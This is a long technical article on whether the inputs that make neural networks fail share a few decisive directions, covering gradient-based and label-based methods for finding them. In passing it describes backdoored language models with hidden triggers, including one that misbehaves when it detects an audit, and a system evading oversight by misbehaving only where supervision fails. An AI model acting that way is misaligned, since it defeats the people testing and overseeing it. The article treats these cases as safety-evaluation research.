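# Low-dimensional structure of failure-inducing inputs in neural networks

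## What does it mean for failures to lie in a low-dimensional subspace?

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps whose settings come from training on examples. The input may be the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and it often has thousands of entries. Networks that work well on average still fail on some inputs, such as when an image classifier mistakes a dog for a cat or a chatbot gives instructions that it should refuse to give. Researchers who study the low-dimensional structure of failures ask whether these inputs have something simple in common, specifically whether a few directions, either among the inputs or among the numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer, determine if the network fails.

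The mathematics comes largely from engineering. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2020) studies structures such as a steel plate whose stiffness varies from place to place in ways nobody can predict exactly. Hundreds of uncertain numbers may describe the plate, yet its response to a load can vary mainly along a few directions and stay nearly constant along the rest, because the physics smooths out the details. Nothing guarantees that a neural network smooths its inputs in the same way, so whether the same holds for networks is an empirical question. The question is also easy to confuse because people use the phrase "failures lie in a subspace" for at least three different claims.

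### Vectors, activations and margins

A *vector* is a list of numbers. A vector of 1,000 numbers marks a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and a *direction* is a vector of length one. The coordinate of a point x along a direction w, written w·x, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If x = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then w·x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The *projection* of x onto w is w multiplied by this coordinate, which gives (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting the projection from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at a right angle to w. A *subspace* is the set of all points that can be reached from the origin by adding multiples of some chosen directions, which are said to *span* it. One direction spans a line, and two directions that aren't parallel span a plane.

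For a given input, each layer of a network turns the previous layer's vector into a new one, called an *activation*. Language models compute an activation at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers often use the activation at the last token of the text, after a chosen layer, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) do in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. This activation is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. In Sadeghi and Becker's three models, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters, it has several thousand entries.

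An image classifier for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, takes 150,528 numbers as input. It scores every possible label and outputs the one with the highest score. For a photograph of a dog, the *margin* g is the score for "dog" minus the highest score of any other label. The margin is positive when the classifier is right, zero at a tie and negative when it fails. Failures can occur naturally, as in a dark or cluttered picture, or result from an *adversarial perturbation*, a small change to the input chosen to make the model fail.

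In one language example, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contains the word "flower". Here the margin can be the score of the correct answer minus the highest score among the wrong answers. If the concern is one particular bad output, the margin can instead compare the unwanted token's score with the highest score of any other token, as Wu and Hilton (2024) do in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

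The *failure set* is the set of all inputs, or all activations, on which the model does the specified wrong thing. Engineers call the margin a limit-state function and usually build it as a limit minus a response, say the largest stress they will tolerate minus the stress in the plate. (Uribe and colleagues count a margin of exactly zero as failure, which makes no difference to anything below.)

How often a model fails depends on its inputs. The word "flower" is rare in physics questions and common in botany ones, so the same fine-tuned Gemma rarely fails on a physics exam but fails too often to be useful on a botany exam. Any claim about failure frequency must therefore specify a *reference distribution*, which is a probability distribution over inputs or activations. The *failure distribution* is the reference distribution restricted to the points that fail and scaled by 1/p, where p is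 the probability of failure, so that its total probability is one.

### Three claims and one example

The *concentration claim* is about where failing points are. It holds that they lie near a low-dimensional subspace, as beads lie near a wire.

The *dependence claim* holds that whether a point fails depends on only a few of its coordinates, while the others may take any value. The span of those few directions is the *failure subspace*. *A near-stationary subspace for ridge approximation* (2016) defines a ridge function as a function of many variables that depends on only a few linear combinations of them, so it is constant along every direction orthogonal to the coefficient vectors of those combinations. If the margin is a ridge function, the dependence claim is true. The claim can also be true when the margin is not a ridge function, because failure depends only on the margin's sign.

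The *control claim* is that moving an activation along a few directions makes the model fail or stops it from failing. The usual way to do this is *steering*, adding a multiple of a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs.

A simple example separates the claims. Suppose we draw points in 1,000 dimensions from a standard Gaussian distribution, so each coordinate is independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A point x fails when its coordinate along a unit vector w exceeds 3. The margin is g(x) = 3 − w·x, and the failure probability is the area under the bell curve beyond 3, which is 0.00135 whatever the number of dimensions. Uribe and colleagues use this as a test problem in up to 1,000 dimensions, with w pointing equally along all the axes. Their method uses the gradients of the margin and finds a one-dimensional failure subspace every time.

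So the dependence claim is true here in its strongest form, with one number deciding everything. The concentration claim is false. A short calculation gives the following typical values:

| | All points | Failing points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Distance between two points | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| Average coordinate along w | 0 | 3.28 |
| Variance along w | 1 | 0.07 |
| Variance along any direction at right angles to w | 1 | 1 |

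Failing points are as far apart as any two points. Their coordinate along w accounts for about 1 percent of their squared length, and the other 99 percent is spread evenly over 999 directions that don't affect failure. In high-dimensional Gaussians generally, nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell whose radius is about the square root of the number of dimensions. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) reports that Katafygiotis and Zuev named this region the Important Ring and used it to explain why sampling around the most central failing point becomes impractical. In the toy case, that point is 3w, at distance 3 from the origin, and a typical failing point is more than 31 units from it.

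In this setting, concentration and dependence nearly exclude each other, so concentration is not a stronger version of dependence. Failing points would lie close to the line through w only if failure required the other 999 coordinates to all be small, and failure would then depend on all 999. If "small" means within 0.1 of zero, the probability of such a point is about 10⁻¹⁰⁹⁸. Real photographs are different because they fill very little of pixel space. Failing photographs will lie near a small set of dimensions simply because all photographs do, so a concentration claim is only interesting if the failing ones occupy fewer dimensions than the rest.

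The boundary between success and failure does not have to be flat either. Uribe and colleagues also test a margin with a curved term. This margin depends on the sum of all the coordinates and the difference between the first two, so the failure subspace has two dimensions whether the whole space has 2 or 1,000. The probability of failure is a few in a million.

As for control, adding 6w to a random point of the toy distribution makes it fail with probability 0.99865. But pushing twice as far along a direction at 60 degrees to w has the same effect. Even a random direction usually works if its sign is right, though the push must then be around 190 units, six times the length of a typical point. Causing failures by pushing along a direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction is w. Judging that also requires knowing how far the push was and how other directions compare.

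Moving inputs along one direction can be enough to cause failure even when failure depends on many directions. In a variant of the earlier example, a point fails when any one of 50 coordinates exceeds 4, which happens with probability 0.0016, close to the earlier figure. Increasing just one of those coordinates by 7 makes almost every point fail. The failure subspace still has 50 dimensions, and decreasing that same coordinate prevents only about one failure in fifty.

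### Detecting a failure and causing one

The toy case has independent coordinates, but the coordinates of real activations are correlated, so a direction can predict failure without helping to cause it. Suppose that some direction u has nearly the same coordinate as w on all ordinary data. An observer can then use u to predict which points will fail, but moving a point along u alone doesn't change whether it fails. The most common evidence for the dependence claim is accurate prediction, which doesn't establish the control claim because the direction may only be correlated with the cause of failure.

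Sadeghi and Becker measured the gap between the best direction for detecting a concept and the best direction for steering a model. They started from the *difference of means*, which is the average activation on one set of texts, such as true answers, minus the average on another, such as false ones. This direction ignores how much the activations vary within each set. Giving less weight to directions along which texts of the same kind already differ a lot corrects for this, and usually makes a better detector. They built a continuous family of directions from the corrected version to the plain difference of means, and tested each one both as a detector and for steering, at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by a fixed amount. For truthfulness and for sentiment, in all three models, the best detector was not the best direction for steering. Steering consistently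 worked better nearer the plain difference of means. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact best direction for steering was much less stable, and changed with the layer and the texts.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a starker example, involving the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. Detectors trained on activations could distinguish three types of behaviour. For one type, steering along a single detector direction changed the type in none of 726 trials, which was no better than steering along random directions. For another, strong steering with eight directions at once changed the type in 14 of 57 examples. The third type had too few examples to draw a conclusion.

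*Whitening* is one practical remedy for correlated coordinates. It is a linear change of coordinates that makes them uncorrelated, each with unit variance. Engineers routinely transform their problems until the reference distribution is a standard Gaussian, as in the toy case. The Gaussian assumption is harder to justify for language models, because uncorrelated coordinates can still be dependent, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that activations have extreme outliers that can survive whitening.

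### Rare failures and the search for bad contexts

At a failure probability of 0.00135, a tester who samples at random needs about 74,000 points to see 100 failures, and a test of 1,000 points has about a one in four chance of seeing none. Somebody who knows w can get 100 failures from any 100 points by pushing each one along w until its coordinate passes 3. The advantage grows as failures get rarer. If the threshold rises from 3 to 6, random sampling needs about 100 billion points to see 100 failures, while the search along w still needs only 100. The search does not by itself measure how often the model fails, but *importance sampling* can estimate this by drawing samples where failures are common and reweighting them to recover the true probability.

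*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) points out that failures this rare become practically significant at the scale of deployment. A model that fails once in ten million prompts and answers a billion prompts a day fails about a hundred times a day. Wu and Hilton note that when the probability of failure is far below one over the number of samples, the observed failure rate is almost always zero, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

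*Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from The Alignment Project, a fund backed in part by the UK government's AI Security Institute, raises the possibility that a system trying to evade human supervision would misbehave only in the few cases where supervision predictably fails. Benchmarks with small samples would miss this misbehavior.

The same agenda lists a related problem that Irving and colleagues (2025) named "eliciting bad contexts". Suppose a model behaves well in one context but would behave badly in some related context, for instance by planting a security hole in the code it writes. The task is to find the second context given the first. Anybody can check a candidate by running the model on it, so all the difficulty is in the search. But with enough optimisation, an attacker can find text that makes almost any model say almost anything, so the mere existence of a bad context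 proves very little. People want to know whether bad contexts occur among the inputs a model will plausibly meet, and that again depends on the reference distribution.

Graham and colleagues built ContextBench to measure progress on this problem. It scores methods on whether their text has the intended effect and how natural it sounds. It has 715 tasks: 205 require text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature, 500 require rewriting a sentence to change the next word of a story, and 10 involve models with a hidden trigger, like the "flower" model. On the trigger tasks, the best search method, which uses gradients to swap tokens one at a time, recovered the single word "flower" in 5.1 percent of attempts. It never recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any signal to guide the search until the whole phrase is in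 place.

Graham and colleagues then tried giving the search a direction. Another of their models answers wrongly when the prompt contains a system log suggesting that the model is being audited, and the ordinary search had never found text resembling that trigger. They trained a linear detector for the trigger on the model's activations and had the search push along the detector's direction. The resulting prompts produced wrong answers in nearly 100 percent of cases. This is the closest thing in a real language model to the search along w, but training the detector required examples of the trigger that the search was meant to find. The method would be useful for unknown failures only if the direction could be found without such examples.

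### Prompts are discrete and activations are not

In that experiment, the direction was in activation space, but the answer had to be text. An image classifier's pixel values can change by small amounts, so a step along a direction in input space gives another image. Text can't be changed this way because there is no word a tenth of the way from "flower" to "stone", so work on language models mostly looks for failure subspaces in activation space. A failure can also be complicated in one space and simple in the other. For example, "flower" may appear anywhere in endlessly many prompts, but a single coordinate at some later layer might still respond to all of them.

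Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one over the random initial weights, standard language models map different prompts to different activations. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations. Each prompt therefore has its own point in activation space, but these points leave almost all of the space empty, because the space is continuous and a model's limited vocabulary and context length allow only finitely many prompts.

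Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) showed in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a difference of means to the activations for one prompt gives, with probability one, a result that matches the activations of no other prompt. Making a model fail by steering it therefore shows that certain activations lead to the failure, but does not establish that any text would produce the same failure.

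The theorem, though, concerns only exact matches. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered activation. In the toy case closeness would not matter, because any prompt whose activation lies beyond the threshold fails, however far that activation is from the steered one.

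## How can the subspace be computed from gradients?

The direction w was known in the toy example, but the important directions in a real network are not known in advance. Anyone who can run the network can still work out how its margin g responds to a small change in each coordinate. The *gradient* ∇g(x) is the list of those rates of change at the point x. It points in the direction in which the margin rises fastest, and a short step perpendicular to it leaves the margin almost unchanged. If failure depends on only a few directions, then gradients at the boundary between success and failure must all lie in the span of those directions.

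Uribe and colleagues collect such gradients and compute the directions they have in common. Their error bound comes from a theorem about a statistical problem, which Zahm, Cui and colleagues proved in *Certified dimension reduction in nonlinear Bayesian inverse problems* (2018).

### Failure probability as Bayesian evidence

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over some unknown quantity. It multiplies the prior by the *likelihood*, which measures how well each possible value explains the data, and divides by the total, known as the *evidence*. The result is the *posterior* distribution. The failure distribution has the same form:

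failure density at x = (1 if x fails, 0 if not) × π(x) / p

Here the reference distribution π acts as the prior, the yes/no failure indicator as the likelihood, and the failure probability p as the evidence. The parallel is purely formal because no data enter the formula, but statisticians had already studied when a posterior differs from its prior along only a few directions.

In that case, a good approximation to the posterior is the prior multiplied by a function of r coordinates, where r is much smaller than the full dimension d. This formula expresses the dependence claim. The approximation changes the distribution of those r coordinates and leaves the rest as they were under the prior, so it does not confine the failing points to a subspace.

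The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the approximation is from the truth. It is the average, over failing points, of the logarithm of the true density divided by the approximate one. Among all the points that share a failing point's r coordinates, some fraction fail. For the best approximation of this kind, the KL divergence is the average, over failing points, of minus the logarithm of that fraction. If the r coordinates determine whether a point fails, the fraction is always 1 and the divergence is 0. A divergence of 0.01 corresponds to a typical fraction of about 99 percent.

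### Smoothing the failure indicator

The theorem of Zahm and colleagues uses the gradient of the log-likelihood, but a yes/no indicator has no useful gradient. Its logarithm is 0 in the failure set and minus infinity everywhere else. The gradient is therefore zero inside the failure set and does not exist at the boundary, which is the only place the indicator changes.

Uribe and colleagues replace the indicator with a smooth function,

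f(x) = Φ(−g(x)/s),

where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. This f is close to 1 where the model clearly fails, ½ on the boundary and close to 0 where the model is clearly right. The number s sets the width of the transition, in the same units as the margin. With s = 0.1, a point with a margin of 0.2 gets f = Φ(−2) = 0.023. As s shrinks to zero, f becomes the indicator again.

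The chain rule gives the gradient:

∇ln f = −(∇g/s) × φ(g/s)/Φ(−g/s),

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The result is always parallel to ∇g, so smoothing changes the length of each gradient but not the line it lies on. The length is close to zero deep inside the failure set, where a small step would make no difference. It is large at points where the model is clearly right, but f is tiny there, so those points carry almost no weight in an average over failures. Points near the boundary do most of the work.

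### The matrix H and its error bound

The central object is a d-by-d matrix,

H = average of ∇ln f ∇ln fᵀ over the failure distribution,

where aaᵀ stands for the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of a. Strictly, the average is over a smoothed failure distribution, proportional to f × π. For any unit vector v, the number vᵀHv is the average squared slope of ln f along v, so H summarises how strongly failure responds to movement in every direction at once.

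An *eigenvector* of H is a direction that H only stretches, and its *eigenvalue* λ is the stretching factor. H has d eigenvectors at right angles to each other. Sorting them from largest eigenvalue to smallest ranks the directions by how much they matter for failure. If an eigenvalue is zero, f does not change along that eigenvector. The first r eigenvectors span the estimated failure subspace, which Uribe and colleagues call the failure-informed subspace.

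The error bound takes three steps when the reference distribution is a standard Gaussian:

1. A result known as a logarithmic Sobolev inequality limits how much a function can vary when its gradient is small. For a smooth function h, it states that the average of h² ln(h²/m) is at most twice the average of |∇h|², where m is the mean of h² over points with the same r coordinates and the right-hand side counts only the part of ∇h outside the subspace.
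2. Set h² = f/p, using the smoothed value of p. The left-hand side is then exactly the KL divergence. Since ∇h = ½h∇ln f, the right-hand side is half the average squared length of the part of ∇ln f outside the subspace.
3. If the subspace is the span of the first r eigenvectors, that average is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. No other choice of r directions makes it smaller.

So

KL ≤ ½(λ_{r+1} + … + λ_d).

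The chosen r is the smallest for which the right-hand side is below a set tolerance. Uribe and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.01. Zahm and colleagues tested the bound's tightness on a Gaussian example where they could calculate the divergence exactly. The bound was about twice the true value when the discarded directions barely mattered.

In the toy example, g(x) = 3 − w·x, so the gradient is −w at every point in the 1,000-dimensional space. Every ∇ln f is a positive multiple of w, so H is a scalar multiple of wwᵀ, with one nonzero eigenvalue and 999 zero eigenvalues. The bound for r = 1 is zero, and a single gradient is enough to find w.

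In the variant with 50 separate triggers, a point fails when any of 50 coordinates exceeds 4. The gradient at each point lies along whichever of these coordinates is largest there. Because the triggers are interchangeable, H has 50 equal eigenvalues, with no gap between them that would justify keeping fewer than 50 directions.

### Why the bound loosens as s shrinks

A smaller s brings f closer to the indicator but also makes H larger. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues, 2026) uses the square of Φ as the smooth function, which makes this easy to see. H then equals a constant times 1/s² times the average of ∇g∇gᵀ under the reference distribution, with each point weighted by exp(−g²/2s²). The weight is significant only in a thin layer around the boundary, whose thickness is proportional to s. The average therefore shrinks in proportion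 to s, and after the division by s², H grows like 1/s.

In the toy example the growth is harmless, since 999 of the eigenvalues are zero and stay zero. Now bend the boundary slightly, so that g(x) = 3 − w·x + 0.025(v·x)², where v is a unit vector at a right angle to w. Failure depends on two directions, though only weakly on v. Using f = Φ(−g/s), the approximate values are:

| s | Eigenvalue along w, flat boundary | Bound if only w is kept, bent boundary |
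|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 35 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 0.3 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 3 |

As s shrinks, the true divergence levels off at about 0.06, while the bound keeps growing without limit. With a tolerance of 0.01, the rule keeps one direction at s = 1 and two at s = 0.1, although the failure set is the same. The ratio of the two eigenvalues hardly changes, so H still ranks the directions correctly after the bound has stopped being informative. Any report of a failure subspace's dimension should therefore include s and the tolerance.

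With a large s, the bound applies to a blurred version of the failure set, so increasing s does not avoid the problem. Breaz and colleagues proved a bound on the estimated failure probability with one term for the smoothing error, which shrinks in proportion to s, and another for the error from discarding directions, which usually grows as s shrinks. The best s is therefore an intermediate value.

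Their guarantee can be loose for rare failures. In the toy example with s = 0.01, the second term is zero and the true probability is 0.00135, but the bound only places the estimate between about 0.0009 and 0.0020.

### The iCEred algorithm

H is an average over failures, and failures are rare. Finding the directions requires failing points, and finding failing points efficiently requires the directions. Uribe and colleagues get around this by starting with so much smoothing that ordinary points carry useful weight, then reducing s in stages. They call the algorithm iCEred, for the improved cross-entropy method with failure-informed dimension reduction. It works like this:

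1. Draw N points from the current sampling distribution, which at the start is the reference distribution. Compute the margin and its gradient at each point.
2. Choose a smaller s. Weight each point by f times the ratio of its reference density to its sampling density. The new s is the value at which the standard deviation of the weights is 1.5 times their mean, which stops a handful of points from dominating.
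3. Estimate H as the weighted average of ∇ln f ∇ln fᵀ.
4. Compute the eigenvectors of H and use the tolerance to choose r.
5. Project the points onto the first r eigenvectors and fit a Gaussian to those r coordinates, using the weighted mean and covariance. Leave the other coordinates with their reference distribution.
6. Draw new points from the fitted distribution and repeat, until f is close enough to the indicator on the sampled points. Importance sampling with the last set of points then gives the failure probability.

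Step 5 has fewer parameters to estimate than a fit in the full space. A general Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has 1,000 means and 500,500 variances and covariances, while a Gaussian along w has only a mean and a variance. The importance weights depend only on the r chosen coordinates, because the sampling and reference distributions agree on all the others. In the toy example, about 86 percent of points drawn from the ideal fit along w fail, compared with 0.135 percent of ordinary points.

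An optional final stage draws extra points from the last fitted distribution, in batches of 50, until the estimated relative error falls to 5 percent. This needs more margin evaluations but no more gradients.

Uribe and colleagues tested the algorithm on three problems. The relative error here is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the estimate.

| Problem | Dimensions | Directions kept | Points per round | Failure probability | Relative error |
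|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary | 2 to 1,000 | 1 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻¹⁰ | Depends on points per round, not on dimension or probability |
| Curved boundary | 2 | 2 (no reduction) | 100 to 5,000 | 6.6 or 4.7 in a million | About 5 percent or less |
| Curved boundary | 334 and 1,000 | 2 | 100 to 5,000 | 6.6 or 4.7 in a million | About 5 percent or less |
| Steel plate | 869 | 3 to 4 on average | 100 to 500 | 3.6 in a million | 4.3 to 5.0 percent |

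On the flat boundary, they also ran two versions of the cross-entropy method that fit a Gaussian in the full space. Unlike iCEred, both became less accurate as the dimension rose. With few points per round, the estimates were less reliable for f = Φ(−g/s) than for a logistic curve. This is because at very small s the computer rounds Φ to zero, which makes the gradient of its logarithm undefined.

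The curved problem always has two relevant directions, so in two dimensions the algorithm has nothing to reduce and becomes the ordinary cross-entropy method. With 1,000 points per round, it estimated 6.61 and 4.74 in a million for two levels of curvature, against true values of 6.62 and 4.73.

These two problems have an exact low-dimensional structure because their formulas were written that way, so the steel plate is a better test. The plate has a hole in the middle and a random load on one edge, and 868 random numbers describe how stiffness varies across it. Failure means the stress at a point near the hole exceeds 320 megapascals. With 100 points per round, iCEred needed about 2,400 evaluations of the margin and 675 gradients. Subset simulation, a standard method for rare failures that doesn't use gradients, needed about 16,200 evaluations and had a relative error of 21.5 percent. The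 two methods gave similar probabilities, 3.6 and 3.75 in a million.

The number of directions in the plate problem varied more than its average suggests, reaching 12 in some runs. Uribe and colleagues attribute its increase over successive rounds to the margin becoming more curved near failure. Shrinking s under a fixed tolerance would also raise the number, as in the bent example, and their results don't separate the two effects.

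When iCEred keeps four directions, the other 865 coordinates still vary, and the method only stops steering them towards failure. Fixing them at their average values could instead change the failure probability, as happened when Uribe and colleagues described the stiffness with fewer random numbers.

Uribe and colleagues quote a rule of thumb for the number of gradients needed to estimate H: N = α r ln d, where r is the number of directions, d is the number of input dimensions, and α is between 2 and 10. This gives 14 to 69 gradients for one direction in 1,000 dimensions, and 54 to 271 for four directions in the plate's 869 dimensions. They offer the rule as intuition and used fixed numbers of gradients in their own experiments.

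Zahm and colleagues proved a related result: if extreme gradients are rare enough, the number of samples required grows with the rank of H rather than with d. They also tested a problem with 200 dimensions, estimating gas concentrations in the atmosphere from simulated satellite data. The error bound computed from an estimated H was always smaller than the true bound, and the gap was widest with few samples and many directions. With about 1,000 samples, the estimated bound was fairly accurate.

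### Active subspaces

An older method uses the same gradients but averages them over all points instead of over failures. It computes

C = average of ∇g∇gᵀ over the reference distribution,

and the span of its leading eigenvectors is the *active subspace*. No smoothing is necessary, because g already has a gradient, and there is no need to find any failures first. The discarded eigenvalues of C bound the average squared error of approximating g by a function of the chosen coordinates. That is an error in the margin across ordinary points, and it can be tiny while the approximation is badly wrong about the few points that fail.

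The two methods agree when the gradient points the same way near the boundary as it does elsewhere. In the toy example, both give w. They can disagree completely when the margin varies in ways unrelated to failure. An example is g(x) = (3 − w·x)e^{v·x}, where v is again perpendicular to w. The exponential is always positive, so a point still fails exactly when w·x exceeds 3. But among ordinary points, the margin changes mostly along v. The leading eigenvector of C is 73 degrees away from w, and its eigenvalue makes up 99 percent of the sum of the eigenvalues. On the boundary, 3 − w·x is zero and the gradient is parallel to w, so as s shrinks, the leading eigenvector of H approaches w and the bound for keeping only that direction falls to zero.

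In the formula of Breaz and colleagues, H is an active-subspace matrix to which only points near the boundary contribute. If ∇ln f is instead averaged over the reference distribution, the theorem of Zahm and colleagues still gives a valid bound, but it is 1/p times larger, where p is the failure probability. That factor is about 740 for the toy example and a million for a failure with a probability of one in a million.

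Zahm and colleagues compared several choices of average on the atmospheric problem. The two matrices averaged over the posterior, which corresponds to the failure distribution here, gave clearly better approximations at every rank than those averaged over the prior or over a Gaussian substitute for the posterior. The comparison shows that the gap also occurs outside contrived formulas, but not how large it would be for rare failures of a network, because the likelihood in this problem was smooth.

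### Gradients in neural networks

Engineers often struggle to get gradients from their simulators, and Breaz and colleagues designed their method for cases where none are available. Gradients are easy to compute for neural networks. *Backpropagation*, the procedure used to train them, works backwards from the output and computes the rate of change with respect to every coordinate in one pass, which takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. Stopping the pass at a chosen layer gives the gradient with respect to that layer's activation.

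The margin g is also easy to compute, because it is a difference between two *logits*, the scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. When there are only two possible answers, the probability the network assigns to the wrong one is already a smooth failure indicator. It equals 1/(1 + e^g), which is the logistic curve of Uribe and colleagues with s = 2.

Two early studies computed active subspaces for image classifiers. In *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace*, Ji, Ren and Law (2019) trained a small network on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They added random noise to one image at a time to see how much the score for the predicted digit varied. Using 667 gradients per image, they found that a single direction captured most of the variation for most images. For one example image, one direction was enough when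 the noise had a standard deviation of 20 or 30, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, but two were needed at 50. A quadratic curve along one direction reproduced the mean and spread of the scores from running the network on 50,000 noisy copies, with about a hundredth of the computation.

This is weaker evidence for a failure subspace than it sounds. Any smooth function is approximately linear in a small enough neighbourhood, and a linear function has only one gradient direction. Ji and colleagues report that the score was close to linear in the noise. Each image also had its own direction, and the study does not show that different images share one.

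Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, averaged over a whole dataset instead. They took VGG-19, a network with 19 main layers, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. At each of several hidden layers they computed the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and counted the directions needed to account for 95 percent of the sum of the eigenvalues. Layers with thousands of coordinates needed only dozens of directions. They then cut off the later layers and replaced them with a projection onto those directions followed by a polynomial. After more training, the new network had about 24 times fewer parameters. (They also used the leading direction to build a single perturbation that fools the classifier on many images, which is a separate question.)

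The directions in this study apply across images, but they describe the loss on all images, not failures specifically. The small number of directions is also less surprising because there are only ten categories. If the network after some layer were linear, every gradient of the loss at that layer would lie in a space of at most nine dimensions, however many coordinates the layer had.

A similar complication arises in language models, which typically compute each token's logit by multiplying a fixed vector by the rescaled activation from the final layer. If g is the difference between two particular tokens' logits, its gradient with respect to that rescaled activation is the same for every prompt, so H has rank one whatever the model has learned. A low rank would only be informative at earlier layers, where the remaining computation could in principle bend the boundary in thousands of directions.

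Anyone making that measurement would also have to deal with a few technical matters:

- The bound assumes a standard Gaussian, so the activations need whitening first. If their covariance matrix is Σ, this means multiplying each gradient by the square root of Σ. Without this step, a direction along which the margin is steep but the activations never vary would look important.
- Many networks use functions with a kink, where the gradient does not exist. Ji and colleagues swapped these for a smooth version, and Cui and colleagues used a substitute value at the kink.
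- H can be very large. For photographs with 150,528 pixel values it has more than 22 billion entries. There is no need to build it, because a standard decomposition of the list of gradients gives the same eigenvectors, as Cui and colleagues point out.
- An estimate of H from N gradients never has more than N nonzero eigenvalues. A hundred gradients in 4,000 dimensions will always seem to occupy at most 100 of them. A fairer check is to choose the subspace using some failures and then measure how much of the gradient falls outside it on others.

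These methods take little compute by the standards of language models. With r = 10 and d = 4,000, the rule of thumb gives about 170 to 830 gradients, assuming failing prompts are already available to compute them on. But none of these five works reports the eigenvalues of H for a trained language model. Uribe and colleagues and Zahm and colleagues applied their methods to physical systems and test formulas, and the two studies of image classifiers averaged over ordinary or noisy images instead of failures.

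## Can the subspace be found from examples of failure alone?

Computing gradients requires access to the network's internals, but a tester may have only a list of inputs marked pass or fail, such as user complaints about a chatbot that runs on somebody else's servers. The tester can still use this list to find a failure subspace. In whitened Gaussian coordinates, failing inputs are distributed differently from inputs as a whole along the directions that affect failure, and identically along the rest. The difference may be in the average or in the variance, and most standard methods detect only one of the two.

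Failures alone are not quite enough. The tester also needs ordinary passing points to compare them with, and these are plentiful when failures are rare.

### The difference of means

The simplest estimate is

δ = average of the failing points − average of the passing points.

In the 1,000-dimensional example, where a point fails when w·x exceeds 3, failing points average 3.28 along w and zero along every other direction. Passing points average almost exactly zero everywhere, so with unlimited data δ points along w. With n failures, the average along each of the other 999 directions is slightly off, with variance 1/n. These errors are individually tiny, but together they have a squared length of about 999/n. If passing points are plentiful, the cosine of the angle between δ and w is therefore about

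3.28 / √(3.28² + 999/n).

This gives a cosine of 0.72 for 100 failures and 0.96 for 1,000, and reaching 0.99 takes about 4,600. The number of failures needed for a given cosine is proportional to the dimension and inversely proportional to the square of the shift in the mean. Using only as many passing inputs as failures is wasteful, since 100 of each gives a cosine of 0.59.

A cosine of 0.72 is good enough for steering, because pushing a point 8.3 units along the estimated direction has the same effect as pushing it 6 units along w. The same cosine is much less useful for detection. If the tester flags every point whose coordinate along the estimated direction exceeds 3, only about 19 percent of the flagged points fail, compared with about 62 percent at a cosine of 0.96.

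### Classifiers, sliced inverse regression and partial least squares

Raw activations are correlated and vary far more along some directions than others. *Linear discriminant analysis* corrects for this by using Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of points with the same label. Sadeghi and Becker's better detectors used a correction of this kind. The method requires estimating Σ, a large matrix whose estimate has no inverse when there are fewer points than dimensions. Passing points can supply most of the data, and adding a small multiple of the identity matrix makes the estimate invertible.

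*Logistic regression* is another linear classifier. It models the probability of failure as 1/(1 + e^(−a·x − b)) and chooses a and b to make the observed labels as likely as possible. Unlike the difference of means, it can exploit passing points that lie just short of the boundary. But a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,001 points in 1,000 dimensions perfectly, even if the labels are random. Therefore, only accuracy on examples outside the training set can be evidence of a failure direction.

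*Sliced inverse regression* reverses the usual question and asks how the average input varies with the output. It whitens the inputs, divides the outputs into slices, and averages the inputs in each slice. The estimated subspace is the span of the leading eigenvectors of

M = Σₕ pₕ mₕ mₕᵀ,

where pₕ is the share of points in slice h and mₕ is their average. As *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (2021) explains, class labels already divide the data, so pass and fail serve as the two slices. Their weighted averages must sum to zero, so both lie on one line through the origin and M has only one nonzero eigenvalue. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification* (2018) identifies this as a weakness of the method, because two labels can never yield more than one direction. If margins are available, finer slices can yield more.

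*Partial least squares* first finds the direction whose coordinate has the largest covariance with the output. If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, this is the direction of δ. The method then removes what that coordinate accounts for and repeats the calculation on the remainder. The later directions only refine a single linear prediction, so they are not separate failure directions. In whitened coordinates, the first direction already gives the best least-squares linear prediction, and the method stops there.

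So with pass/fail labels and whitened Gaussian inputs, all these methods estimate the same single direction. They find nothing if failures are symmetric about the origin, for instance when w·x is above 3 or below −3, because the failing inputs then average to zero.

### Why principal component analysis can rank the decisive direction last

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) uses variance instead of the mean. It computes the covariance matrix of the points,

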